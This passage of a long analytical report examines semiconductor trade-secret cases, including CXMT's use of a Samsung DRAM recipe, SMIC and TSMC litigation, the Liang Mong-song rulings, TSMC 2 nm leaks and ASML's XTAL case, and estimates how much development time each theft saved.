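In June 2020, nearly four years after Park copied his notes, CXMT employees obtained DRAM process technology from SK Hynix through a subcontractor, according to the prosecutors. The prosecutors describe this as part of the same development effort, which suggests that Samsung's recipe had not solved all of CXMT's problems, although CXMT might have wanted the technology for a later generation. If the prosecutors are right, the 2023 process combined knowledge from at least two rivals and an equipment supplier.

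### Verdicts and testimony

The investigation grew out of a separate case about leaked deposition equipment. Investigators searching a seized server found a presentation file containing photographs of Samsung's 18 nm recipe. The photographs are evidence independent of the testimony of Jeon, a defendant who hoped for a lighter sentence. Park, who was in China, complained to Jeon that Kim had taken the photographs after being told not to.

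| Person | Role | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | CXMT's first head of development | Convicted; six years and four months in prison and a fine of 200 million won |
| Bang | Employee of a Samsung partner company | Convicted; two and a half years, plus three months added at the retrial |
| Jeon | Planned equipment purchases at CXMT | Convicted; five years on appeal |
| Yang and others | Yang was CXMT's second head of development | Indicted in 2025 and contesting the charges |
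| Park | Alleged to have copied the recipe | In hiding in China; Interpol red notice |

A Seoul court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison in February 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. On appeal, the defendants admitted all the charges, as Financial News (2025) reported, and the court reduced Kim's term to six years, partly because he had not directly taken part in leaking some of Samsung's core technology. The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial because it regarded acquiring, using and disclosing a trade secret as separate crimes. The retrial ended in April 2026 with a term of six years and four months, according to Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. A third defendant in the case received a suspended sentence of two months.

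Prosecutors indicted Jeon in May 2025 for leaking and using a national core technology, a category of know-how that South Korean law protects especially strictly. The trial court found that he had knowingly taken part in using Samsung's leaked technology, and in April 2026 sentenced him to seven years. The court also doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in his favour.

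On 22 October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Jeon's sentence to five years, according to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*. The court said he had gathered information about equipment but had not worked directly on development, and was helping to establish the truth as a witness in other cases. Both sides had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

Jeon therefore had a reason to tell prosecutors what they wanted to hear. He denied the charges throughout his first trial and argued that Samsung's former engineers could have rebuilt the recipe from memory. On appeal he said he thought this was impossible. His later account fits the photographs and the notebook better, but his statements about how weak the first recipe was and how quickly it improved have less independent support. Any estimate of the time saved depends heavily on those statements.

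In December 2025 prosecutors announced that they had indicted ten people, including Jeon and Yang. Five of the ten were in custody. Prosecutors say Yang and two others from the second development team each received 1.5 to 3 billion won over four to six years, three to five times their pay at Samsung.

Most of the defendants other than Jeon say they did not know anyone had obtained the recipe illegally. They argue that the former Samsung engineers developed CXMT's process by pooling their experience and memories. This could be partly true. The 536-step recipe may show only what a team of about ten could remember, and the larger team CXMT hired later would have remembered more. Someone who joined in 2018 might also have seen a finished CXMT recipe without knowing where it came from. The photographs and the notebook are evidence that Samsung's recipe reached people at CXMT, but they do not show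 what each of the accused knew.

CXMT and Chinese officials had not commented on the case when Diep Anh wrote about it in December 2025. All known defendants are individuals, not the company.

Other evidence shows that people at CXMT expected trouble. Jeon admitted that staff were told to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols on WeChat if they were arrested or barred from travelling. Executives used a code name for Samsung, and some Korean employees officially worked for a fertiliser company. Some of this secrecy would make sense even for lawful hiring, because Samsung could have tried to enforce non-compete agreements.

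### Money, machines, patents and people

CXMT had other advantages besides the theft, and several were probably just as necessary. The local government provided 2.6 trillion won, more than Samsung had spent developing the 18 nm process. Investors also tolerated losses of roughly 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) between 2022 and 2024, partly caused by a slump in memory prices. A company that needed to make a profit soon might have given up before its yields were good enough.

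China's money and interest in making DRAM did not guarantee a successful producer. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, announced plans for a DRAM business in 2019 but dropped them within a few years without reaching production. Its parent company was in financial trouble, so the comparison with CXMT is imperfect.

CXMT also bought its main machines from American, Japanese and European suppliers, with few restrictions until October 2022. The United States then limited sales of equipment for making DRAM at 18 nm or below, just before CXMT began mass-producing at that node. Samsung's recipe would have been worth far less if CXMT had lost access to foreign machines in 2018, because the company would have had to adapt the recipe to Chinese equipment that in many cases did not yet exist.

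CXMT got its lawful technology mainly from Qimonda, which went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT said in 2019 that it had obtained more than ten million Qimonda documents, about 2.8 terabytes of data. That year it also licensed Qimonda's DRAM patents from Polaris Innovations, which then owned them. The licence gave it some protection against lawsuits when it began to sell memory. The documents described a basic layout for memory cells that the rest of the industry had since moved towards.

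But Qimonda's most advanced process was 46 nm, several generations behind Samsung's. Its files could help CXMT's engineers understand how DRAM works and why certain structures fail, but they contained no settings for features less than half that size. Park's 12 pages may have been more useful for the 18 nm process than millions of older documents.

The contribution of the engineers CXMT hired is harder to separate from that of the theft. CXMT offered them at least twice their previous pay after tax, and some packages reached 3 billion won. They could choose machines, train Chinese colleagues and recognise faults they had seen at Samsung. CXMT could have hired many of them lawfully if they had not brought Samsung's secrets with them. It also recruited outside South Korea, according to Edaily.

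By 2026 CXMT had 7,491 research and development staff, over 60% more than a year earlier and about 78% as many as SK Hynix, according to Cho (2026), in *We’ll Pay Five Times Your Annual Salary”… China’s CXMT Targets Samsung Nix*. An organisation that large can do a lot of its own development, and CXMT's recent progress suggests that it does. By early 2025 TechInsights had found CXMT's fourth-generation memory in a retail product. It measured the process at 16 nm and found that the chip stored 2.3 times as much data per square millimetre as the 2019 product. Li reported at the time that CXMT planned to begin mass-producing 15 nm DRAM in late 2026. On 20 September 2026 the company announced mass production of its fifth generation, presumably the 15 nm process. CXMT therefore seems to have met this target, after missing its first 18 nm target by about five years.

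Samsung's 18 nm recipe does not cover these later generations, although it gave CXMT's engineers a working process to improve. The SK Hynix allegation makes it plausible that further theft also helped. CXMT still has not caught up. The brokerage report *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (2026) treats the fifth generation as comparable to the process the industry calls 1a. Micron began shipping 1a memory in January 2021, so CXMT was more than five and a half years behind on that measure, compared with about seven years at 18 nm. 박 cites lower industry estimates of around three years in some areas.

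### How much time the recipe saved

Without Samsung's recipe and the other stolen documents, CXMT would still have had the same money, imported machines, Qimonda files and lawfully hired engineers. It would have known that 18 nm DRAM was possible, and it could have bought Samsung's chips and cut them open to see the finished structures. But it would have had to find the missing steps and most of the settings itself.

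Much of that search would have been waiting. A DRAM wafer spends roughly two to three months in the factory before anyone can test finished chips, so a mistake in an early step may stay hidden for that long. If CXMT's engineers had needed six to twelve more rounds of full trials to turn the 536-step recipe into one that worked, those rounds would have taken 12 to 36 months. This example assumes so few rounds for 79 missing steps because the engineers could have tested some steps separately and run several trials at once.

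A better recipe would also have improved CXMT's yield at the start of production. In the defect model used earlier for logic chips, halving the initial defect density saves 8 to 17 months if the learning time is one to two years. DRAM makers can repair some faulty chips by switching in spare rows of memory cells, so the saving for CXMT may have been at the lower end. Adding the two parts gives a total saving of 20 to 53 months.

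Some of that overlaps, because engineers searching for missing steps also learn how to reduce defects. The hired engineers and dissected chips would also have supplied part of the missing knowledge. If they had supplied half, the lower figure would fall to 10 months. A reasonable range for the time saved is therefore about one to four years, and two to three seems most likely. Without the stolen documents, CXMT would probably have begun mass-producing 18 nm DRAM between 2024 and 2027.

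Two comparisons suggest that the range is about right. Samsung, the first to develop the process, needed five years. CXMT could see from Samsung's chips which structures worked, so the recipe probably saved it less than five years. The Taiwanese memory maker Nanya is a closer comparison. It had decades of experience and a 20 nm process licensed from Micron, which it brought into volume production in 2017. It then took roughly five years to develop its own 10 nm-class process, the category that includes 18 nm, and start production. CXMT took about four years to get from its 22 nm chip to 18 nm, with far less experience but more money.

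Tom's Hardware repeats a claim that CXMT mass-produced comparable memory "two years earlier than expected". Two years is within the range, but the article does not say whose expectation it was, and it dates the production to 2024 instead of 2023.

The estimate depends most on Jeon's account of the first recipe. If the 536 steps were already close to working, or if Park could have corrected them without his notes, the theft may have saved only a few months. It would have saved more than four years if, without the theft, CXMT's equipment purchases would have slipped past October 2022, when the United States was restricting sales of machines for 18 nm DRAM. A two-year delay in the process could then have become a much longer delay in production.

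The range also covers only the stolen documents. Without both the documents and the engineers from Samsung, CXMT would have had Qimonda's old files, a new factory and few people who had ever run a modern DRAM line. It might have needed many more years to reach 18 nm, or its backers might have given up first.

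## Recruited engineers and advanced logic chips at SMIC

CXMT obtained Samsung's recipe and Samsung's engineers at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. SMIC, which makes logic chips, recruited heavily from TSMC in two periods. In the early 2000s it also took TSMC's trade secrets, as an American jury later found. From 2017 it caught up quickly under a former TSMC research director, and no court has found that it used stolen files. Comparing the two periods gives some idea of what recruits can achieve with and without stolen documents.

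### SMIC's first factory

Richard Chang, a Taiwanese American executive, founded SMIC in 2000 and hired a team of engineers from TSMC, according to the business site Verdict. SMIC began installing equipment in its first factory in August 2001 and had qualified production by December. By then it was running four processes and making 18 products, SemiWiki reports. The magazine Semiconductor International gave SMIC a "Fab of the Year" award in 2003, and TSMC later cited the award as evidence that SMIC had moved suspiciously fast.

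TSMC sued SMIC in California in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them for trade secrets (TSMC, 2003). Investigators in Taiwan had seized an email in which an SMIC officer asked an employee still at TSMC for six process flows, with process targets and equipment types. The officer apologised for the long list, saying "we need a lot of material to set up the new operation".

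According to TSMC's summary of a later filing, one former SMIC engineer estimated in a sworn statement that SMIC had copied 90% of its 0.18-micron (180 nm) logic process from TSMC. Others said that staff called TSMC's technology BKM1, short for "Best Known Method 1". TSMC also took apart an SMIC chip and found that it closely resembled TSMC's own but looked little like a chip from Singapore's Chartered Semiconductor, the only company reported to have licensed a 0.18-micron logic process to SMIC.

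SMIC responded that an American court had no jurisdiction, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chip rivals step up their court battle*. SMIC still raised $1.8 billion in its initial public offering a few months after TSMC sued, as TSMC's law firm, Keker & Van Nest, notes.

In 2005 SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $175 million, and the two companies signed a cross-licensing deal. TSMC sued again in August 2006, alleging that SMIC had broken the agreement and was using TSMC's secrets in its 0.13-micron and smaller processes. TSMC alleged in the complaint that SMIC had copied documents down to the typing errors, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*.

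In September 2007 the court found a "significant probability" that SMIC was still using TSMC's information, according to a summary by TSMC (2007). But it did not issue a full injunction. It reasoned that TSMC could recover lost sales after the trial, while a mistaken injunction would badly hurt the much smaller SMIC. SMIC then argued that TSMC had tricked it into the 2005 settlement, but a judge rejected this claim (Coe, 2009, *SMIC Not Defrauded In TSMC Deal Dispute*).

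In November 2009 the jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade secret claims, and the companies settled before it could decide on damages. SMIC agreed to pay $200 million in cash, most of it in instalments through 2013, according to *China chip maker to pay $200 mln to settle TSMC claims* (2009). It also gave TSMC shares and warrants worth about $90 million. The deal ended TSMC's claim to $40 million still owed from their 2005 settlement and let SMIC keep using the disputed technology, according to CNIPA's *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement*. SMIC paid about $335 million in cash for the two settlements. Even with the shares and warrants, the total was less than a quarter of what it had raised from investors in 2004.

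Of all the cases involving TSMC, this one has the best evidence that TSMC's secrets reached a rival's production line. How much time they saved is less clear, because SMIC also had the Chartered licence and many engineers who had run similar factories, and the 0.18-micron process was already a few years old. Another Shanghai foundry, Grace Semiconductor, started in the same year with Taiwanese management and foreign licences but did not begin production until 2003, two years after SMIC. Grace also had management and funding problems, so copying probably does not explain the whole gap.

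The table compares roughly when each company began volume production.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | SMIC's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 micron | 1999 | End of 2001 | 2 to 3 years |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2006 | 2 years |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 2009–10 | 3 to 4 years |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 14/16 nm | 2015 | End of 2019 | More than 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |

SMIC was closest to TSMC in its first few years and then fell further behind, as one would expect if the stolen process gave it a better start but did not help it develop the next ones. Its financial losses may also have slowed it, since each new generation of factory cost more. Part of the gap is due to how fast TSMC advanced. When SMIC reached 28 nm in 2015, it was several generations behind TSMC but only about a year and a half behind UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, according to figures in Electronics360.

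### Liang Mong-song at Samsung

Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC and worked on FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that foundries adopted at 14 and 16 nm. He left in 2009, after TSMC passed him over for promotion. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) describes what happened next, drawing on the confidential court verdicts.

Liang told TSMC that he would teach at a Taiwanese university, but six months later he was a visiting professor at South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University, which has close ties to Samsung. TSMC's lawyers found that he was teaching at Samsung's training institute, inside its factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. He spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea, supposedly to teach one three-hour class a week. In July 2011, a few months after his non-compete agreement expired, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's logic-chip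 division, and five former TSMC colleagues went with him.

TSMC sued Liang that year. The trial court ordered him not to disclose TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, but let him keep working for Samsung because his non-compete agreement had expired. In May 2014 a higher court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld this in August 2015. It was the first time a Taiwanese court had barred an executive from working for a competitor after his non-compete agreement expired, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). The orders were meant to prevent leaks and did not establish that Samsung's chips contained TSMC's secrets. TSMC chose not to sue Samsung.

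TSMC's main technical evidence was a report by outside experts who compared several generations of chips under electron microscopes. Samsung's 65 nm chips resembled those of IBM, which had supplied Samsung's technology. Its 45, 32 and 28 nm chips looked more and more like TSMC's, and the experts listed seven key process areas that were nearly identical. They said Samsung's and TSMC's upcoming 14 and 16 nm chips could be hard to tell apart by structure alone.

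The dates only partly fit this account. Samsung announced a 45 nm phone processor in July 2009, a month before Liang began teaching in South Korea, so he can hardly be the reason that generation resembled TSMC's. At 28 nm, Samsung formed the metal gate, one of the most important parts of the transistor, before the hottest manufacturing steps, while TSMC formed it afterwards. In January 2011, six months before Liang formally joined Samsung, IBM and its partners, including Samsung, announced that at 20 nm they would switch to forming the gate after those steps.

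Samsung began mass-producing 14 nm chips in December 2014, at least six months before TSMC's 16 nm chips. An executive at a chip design company told Chen that Samsung could not have caught up so fast without know-how from TSMC. ExtremeTech (2015) described a similar argument, that Samsung had jumped ahead by hiring several critical TSMC employees, especially Liang. But Samsung had also done years of research with IBM, and it largely skipped the 20 nm generation, while TSMC spent 2014 making 20 nm chips for Apple. That choice alone could explain a six-month lead. The lead also did not last, as TSMC won all the orders for Apple's next phone processor in 2016. Liang probably helped Samsung choose the right approach to FinFETs and avoid some mistakes, but he seems responsible for at most part of its lead.

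### Liang at SMIC

Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in late 2017. Two years later, SMIC became the first Chinese company to begin volume production of 14 nm FinFET chips (AnandTech, *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips*, 2019). The volumes were so small that SMIC stopped reporting them separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Mass Produces 14nm Nodes, Advances To 5nm, 7nm*.

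In December 2020 SMIC's board appointed Chiang Shang-yi, Liang's former superior at TSMC, as vice chairman, and Liang offered to resign. In his letter, translated in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he said that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, and that an average company would need more than ten. Liang was defending his record, and SMIC had already been making 28 nm chips for two years when he arrived. But later evidence supported his claim about 7 nm. In July 2022 TechInsights reported that SMIC had been shipping a 7 nm chip for a year. Liang had stayed on as co-chief executive, while Chiang left in 2021.

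The chip was a processor for mining Bitcoin. TechInsights said its first images suggested "a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology" (Manners, 2022, *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*). After a fuller analysis, it wrote more cautiously of "many similarities" (*Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*). eeNews Europe argued that the process was closer to 10 nm than 7 nm, and that nobody should have been surprised that SMIC could reach it without EUV machines (*Misplaced outrage over near 7nm SMIC chip*). TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use EUV either, so SMIC had a working example to follow.

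SMIC could have arrived at a similar process in several ways. Its engineers could have bought a phone with a TSMC 7 nm chip, on sale since 2018, and measured the chip's structures. Recruits from TSMC could have remembered which options had worked. The two companies also used many of the same machines, which limits the process choices. Someone could also have supplied TSMC's files. TechInsights' analysis cannot distinguish between these possibilities. As Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, it does not show which machines made the chip. It also does not show who first worked out the settings.

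SMIC's newer processes look less like copies. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's third version of 7 nm, and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6.

| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
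| Height of a basic circuit block | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the lowest layer of wires | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Spacing of the next layer of wires | 38 nm | 57 nm |

SMIC's gate spacing is identical to N6's, but SMIC arranges the wires differently and places electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do. To print the finest wires without EUV, it seems to divide each printed line into four, which adds steps, cost and chances for error. An engineer who remembered N6 perfectly would not have known how to do all this. Some of the techniques had appeared in Intel chips and in chips made with other TSMC processes, so SMIC may have learned them by taking those chips apart. Even so, SMIC must have done a lot of its own development to make them work together without EUV.

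N6 went into volume production at the end of 2020, and phones with N+3 chips went on sale in late 2025, so SMIC was about five years behind on this measure. That matches an ITIF estimate reported by Evertiq.

### The person or the money

SMIC had plenty of money before Liang arrived. State subsidies equalled 40% of its revenue from 2014 to 2018, compared with about 3% for TSMC, Samsung and Intel, according to OECD figures cited in Tiffert's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*. Before Liang came, the government had also made 14 nm production by 2020 a national goal, and in 2015 SMIC had set up a joint project with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec to develop it. SMIC reached 14 nm roughly on schedule, though without Liang it might well have missed the date, as companies often do.

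Liang's influence is easier to see at 7 nm. SMIC shipped its first 7 nm chip less than two years after starting 14 nm production. TSMC had taken about three years to get from 16 nm to 7 nm, and Samsung nearly four to get from 14 nm to 7 nm. A sudden rise in spending does not explain SMIC's speed, because its annual investment stayed at roughly $2 billion to $2.7 billion from 2016 to 2019 and more than doubled only in 2020. But SMIC's first 7 nm chip was a Bitcoin miner, a small, repetitive design that is relatively easy to make on a new process. Measured to the Huawei phone processor of August 2023, SMIC took almost four years, about as long as Samsung. Liang and his fellow recruits may therefore have saved SMIC up to two years at 7 nm, and perhaps much less.

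Neither expertise nor money seems to have been enough. Before rejoining SMIC, Chiang ran HSMC, a Wuhan start-up that planned to make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. He was at least as distinguished as Liang and had headed all of TSMC's research, but HSMC ran out of money in 2020 without making a commercial chip. The American foundry GlobalFoundries had experienced engineers and a 7 nm process well under way when it abandoned the process in 2018 because of the cost. SMIC itself had subsidies and Taiwanese managers for years and still reached 28 nm four years late.

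SMIC could buy almost every machine it needed except EUV machines until December 2020, when the United States put it on a trade blacklist. By then, Liang's letter described the 7 nm process as developed. If Liang had arrived three years later, he would have had much more trouble equipping the factory. SMIC gained a large customer only afterwards, when Huawei, which had lost access to TSMC in 2020, needed it for its best chips. Huawei's demand helps explain why SMIC went on to invest in large-scale 7 nm production, but not how it made the first chip.

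Once recruited engineers have helped build a process, it can spread to other companies without them. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong on government orders.

### The 2 nm files and the 21 documents

TSMC's recent cases involve much smaller leaks, and the most serious one benefited Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. Chen Li-ming had worked in a yield department at TSMC before joining Tokyo Electron's marketing staff, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops so he could photograph the screens. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database, so he borrowed the login of a colleague who did not know what it was for. The files included details of TSMC's 2 nm process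 and experimental results, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and two other engineers to three and two years. The Supreme Court rejected the two appeals on 30 July, making the sentences final. A Tokyo Electron employee who had destroyed evidence received a ten-month suspended sentence (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*).

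Chen Li-ming wanted to help Tokyo Electron win orders for TSMC's advanced production lines. A supplier could use TSMC's test results to see where its machine fell short and what to improve before the next evaluation. If the plan had worked, TSMC itself would have used the machines improved with the stolen information, and rival suppliers would have lost orders. Tokyo Electron also sells machines to other chipmakers, who might have benefited later. In August 2025 the company said it had dismissed an employee and found no sign that the information had reached third parties. There is no public evidence that the information affected a machine in production or another company's chips.

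The other case does concern China. On 20 July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also named Chen, for copying 21 documents about technology that Taiwan classes as nationally important. They say that in 2023 and 2024 he and a partner from Hong Kong set up CSMAC, a company in China that analyses semiconductor materials. The prosecutors want a seven-year sentence. *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the partner has died and that TSMC recovered all the copies after an internal investigation. James adds that the case grew out of an inquiry into an alleged espionage network with links to the Chinese military. Reports disagree on the number of defendants, and *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) lists four.

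No public evidence so far suggests that the 21 documents reached a factory. Someone could have read the copies before they were recovered, but they would cover only a small part of a manufacturing process. An analysis company could still have found them useful. Chipmakers send such companies samples of failed chips, and knowing what TSMC's structures should look like would help them tell customers what had gone wrong.

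### Where lawful hiring ends

These cases are tiny compared with ordinary recruitment. Tiffert cites a 2019 report that more than 3,000 engineers, equal to nearly 10% of Taiwan's semiconductor research workforce, had moved from Taiwan to China for two to three times their old pay. Most would have brought skills that their former employers had no right to keep.

SMIC's email of the early 2000s was clearly improper, because an SMIC officer asked a serving TSMC employee for specific documents. The request would have been improper even if SMIC had never hired her. Engineers can also take secrets to help them get hired. In August 2026 prosecutors indicted a former senior engineer at the memory maker Nanya, who they say secretly filmed confidential information to get a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026)). Whatever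 the contract says, an employer who hires someone on those terms is paying for the files as well as the engineer.

Liang's case is harder because the public record does not show that he took any documents. Much of his value lay in judging which of several approaches would work, and a court can't order him to forget that. TSMC had tried to keep him away from rivals by holding back half of his bonus shares for two years. It released the shares, worth more than NT$100 million (over $3 million), after he promised not to join Samsung. He joined Samsung two months after the last payment. This kind of conduct, along with his teaching at Samsung's factory complex, influenced the higher court more than proof that any particular secret had leaked.

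The order prohibited revealing information about TSMC's research staff, which a recruiter may want more than a process recipe. A former research director knows which engineer solved a given problem, who is unhappy and what it would take to hire them. A rival can use that knowledge to recruit a whole team, and each engineer can move lawfully.

Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged a headhunting firm with illegally poaching engineers for a Chinese AI chip company, according to South China Morning Post's *Are Taiwan's job-hopping chip engineers traitors or patriots?*. Such cases can make recruitment slower and more expensive, but they do not stop an engineer from applying for a job abroad. A company that can wait two years for a non-compete agreement to expire can often hire the engineer it wants legally. Some of what the engineer knows will be out of date by then, but they will still be able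 to solve problems on the next process.

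## Stolen knowledge of chipmaking machines

SMIC reached 7 nm on machines bought from foreign suppliers. Export controls now block many of those purchases, so China is trying to build its own machines. ASML's EUV lithography machine is the hardest to copy. Courts and news reports describe three cases in which ASML employees took the company's files, and only one, which involved software, is known to have led to a product.

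### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which passes through air and glass. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print much finer patterns in a single exposure, but air and glass absorb it. An EUV machine therefore works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

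The machine makes EUV light from droplets of molten tin, each about 0.03 mm across, which a nozzle shoots into a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger one turns the disc into plasma, which gives off the light. The laser hits the tin 50,000 times a second and heats the plasma to 200,000°C, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), an investigation of China's attempt to copy the machine. A curved mirror collects the light, and flowing hydrogen keeps tin from building up on the mirror.

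About ten more mirrors carry the light to the mask, which holds the chip's pattern, and then to the wafer. Each mirror has dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects about 70% of the light. The mask is a mirror too, so the light bounces about 11 times, and only about 2% of it (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer. If a rival's mirrors reflected 65%, its wafers would get less than half as much light from an equally bright source. The mirrors also have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre, because bumps scatter light and blur the pattern.

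The mask and the wafer each sit on a stage, a platform that magnets lift and push. Both stages move at once while the machine scans the pattern onto the wafer through a narrow strip of light. Because the pattern on the mask is four times as large as the printed one, the mask must move exactly four times as fast as the wafer. Each new layer must line up with those below it to within one or two nanometres.

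Control software coordinates all of this. Sensors map each wafer's height and position before exposure, and the software adjusts the stages and mirrors to compensate for uneven wafers and for parts that warp slightly as they heat up.

### Who holds the knowledge

ASML designs and assembles the machine but buys some of the most difficult parts from other companies. A thief with ASML's files would have the specifications for those parts, but probably not the methods for making them.

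| Part | Who makes it | What ASML's files would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Trumpf (Germany) | How to build and tune the laser |
| Tin droplets and plasma chamber | ASML, through Cymer, a Californian company it bought in 2013 | Relatively little |
| Mirrors | Carl Zeiss SMT (Germany) | How to polish, coat and measure them |
| Stages and wafer handling | ASML, with parts from companies such as VDL (Netherlands) | Some suppliers' production methods |
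| Software | ASML, including Brion, a Californian company it bought in 2007 | Relatively little |

Some knowledge comes from work that ASML and its suppliers do together. For example, ASML's *Annual Report 2022* describes a plan to save energy by stopping the laser from firing between exposures. ASML and its suppliers found that the machine would need extra hardware to keep the beam stable. An engineer with only the laser maker's files might not know how the beam behaves inside ASML's machine, and one with only ASML's drawings might not know what the extra hardware was for.

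Even a perfect copy of ASML's machine could not print chips without EUV masks, light-sensitive coatings and inspection machines, many of which come from Japanese companies.

### XTAL and Dongfang Jingyuan

The XTAL case centred on optical proximity correction (OPC) software, which corrects a chip's pattern before it goes onto the mask. Light spreads around the edges of small shapes, so a sharp corner on the mask prints as a rounded one and a thin line may come out too short. OPC software works out how to distort the shapes on the mask so that the pattern prints as intended.

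Zongchang Yu, a former ASML engineer, founded XTAL in California in January 2014 and Dongfang Jingyuan in Beijing a month later. XTAL then hired engineers from the ASML division that developed OPC software. One of them, Wanyu Li, took all two million lines of the source code. ASML's forensic experts testified that he had uploaded part of it to a server that about 30 engineers at XTAL and Dongfang Jingyuan could access, according to a Bloomberg investigation republished by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

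XTAL's lawyer admitted that Li had stolen the code but said that nobody else at XTAL knew he had it and that the company never used it. But the experts testified that Yu was on emails in which his staff discussed using ASML's code to speed up their work. Yu also had copies of confidential ASML manuals, and in one email he described material as "very good reference for our modeling work".

In January 2016 XTAL won a $27 million contract to supply OPC software to Samsung. ASML told the jury that XTAL had needed two years to replicate technology that took ASML ten years and $100 million to develop. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the theft, because XTAL's engineers had already worked on this kind of software at ASML and would probably have needed far less than ten years even without the files. Still, no other known theft of ASML's technology led to a product as quickly.

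The jury found for ASML in November 2018, and the court entered a final judgment of $845 million in May 2019. ASML (2019) said the sum was based mainly on the research and development costs that XTAL had saved. The jury also found that XTAL had acted maliciously, which entitled ASML to punitive damages, so the award is a poor measure of the theft's value. XTAL was bankrupt and could not pay, but ASML received most of its intellectual property. ASML said the discovery of the theft had stopped XTAL's work for Samsung.

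Dongfang Jingyuan survived. ASML's lawyers called it and XTAL essentially the same company, and told the court that the theft was a plot to get technology for the Chinese government. A few months later, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, rejected the idea of a national conspiracy and blamed a handful of employees who wanted to get rich. The lawyers had a reason to emphasize the Chinese connection, but ASML also had reasons to play it down, since China was its third-biggest market.

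ASML said in its annual report for 2021 that a company associated with XTAL was marketing products in China that might infringe ASML's rights (Taipei Times, 2022). The company, Dongfang, replied that it does its own research and respects intellectual property, according to the Global Times. ASML thought it was too early to sue, van Gerven wrote in *ASML suspects stolen IP is being commercialized in China*. No court is known to have ruled on whether Dongfang's products contain ASML's secrets.

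Dongfang now sells manufacturing software and machines that measure chips during production. It has applied to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, where it hopes to raise 2.5 billion yuan (about $350 million). In July 2026 the application reached the stage at which the exchange questions applicants, according to Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired about* (2026). If Dongfang's OPC software derives from ASML's, the theft has helped create a lasting domestic supplier.

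### The 2023 data theft and the Russian files

In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken confidential data. People with knowledge of the case told Bloomberg that the data came from Teamcenter, a program ASML's teams use to store and share technical information about its machines (Taipei Times, 2023). ASML said it did not consider the theft "material to our business" but that the theft might have broken export rules (BBC, *US-China chip war*).

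The former employee later worked at Huawei for a time, according to a Dutch newspaper quoted in Bloomberg's *Ex-ASML Staff Accused of Theft Went to Work for Huawei, NRC Says* (2023). Huawei helps coordinate China's EUV project, so the data may have been useful to that project, but nobody has publicly linked the data to any machine or part. A system like Teamcenter can hold drawings, parts lists and records of design changes, including versions that failed.

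In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced German Aksenov, a former employee of ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, to three years in prison for hacking and for breaking sanctions on Russia. He had copied files from both companies and shared information about chip production lines with someone in Russia, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025). He used Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024, according to the law firm Duane Morris' summary of the judgment, *Netherlands* (2025). The court acquitted him of carrying files to Russia on USB sticks and, as Newsday reported, of taking payment. At an earlier hearing, prosecutors cited a Dutch intelligence report that he had contact with Russia's foreign intelligence service (Computable). Aksenov denied being a spy and said he had kept the files for his own use.

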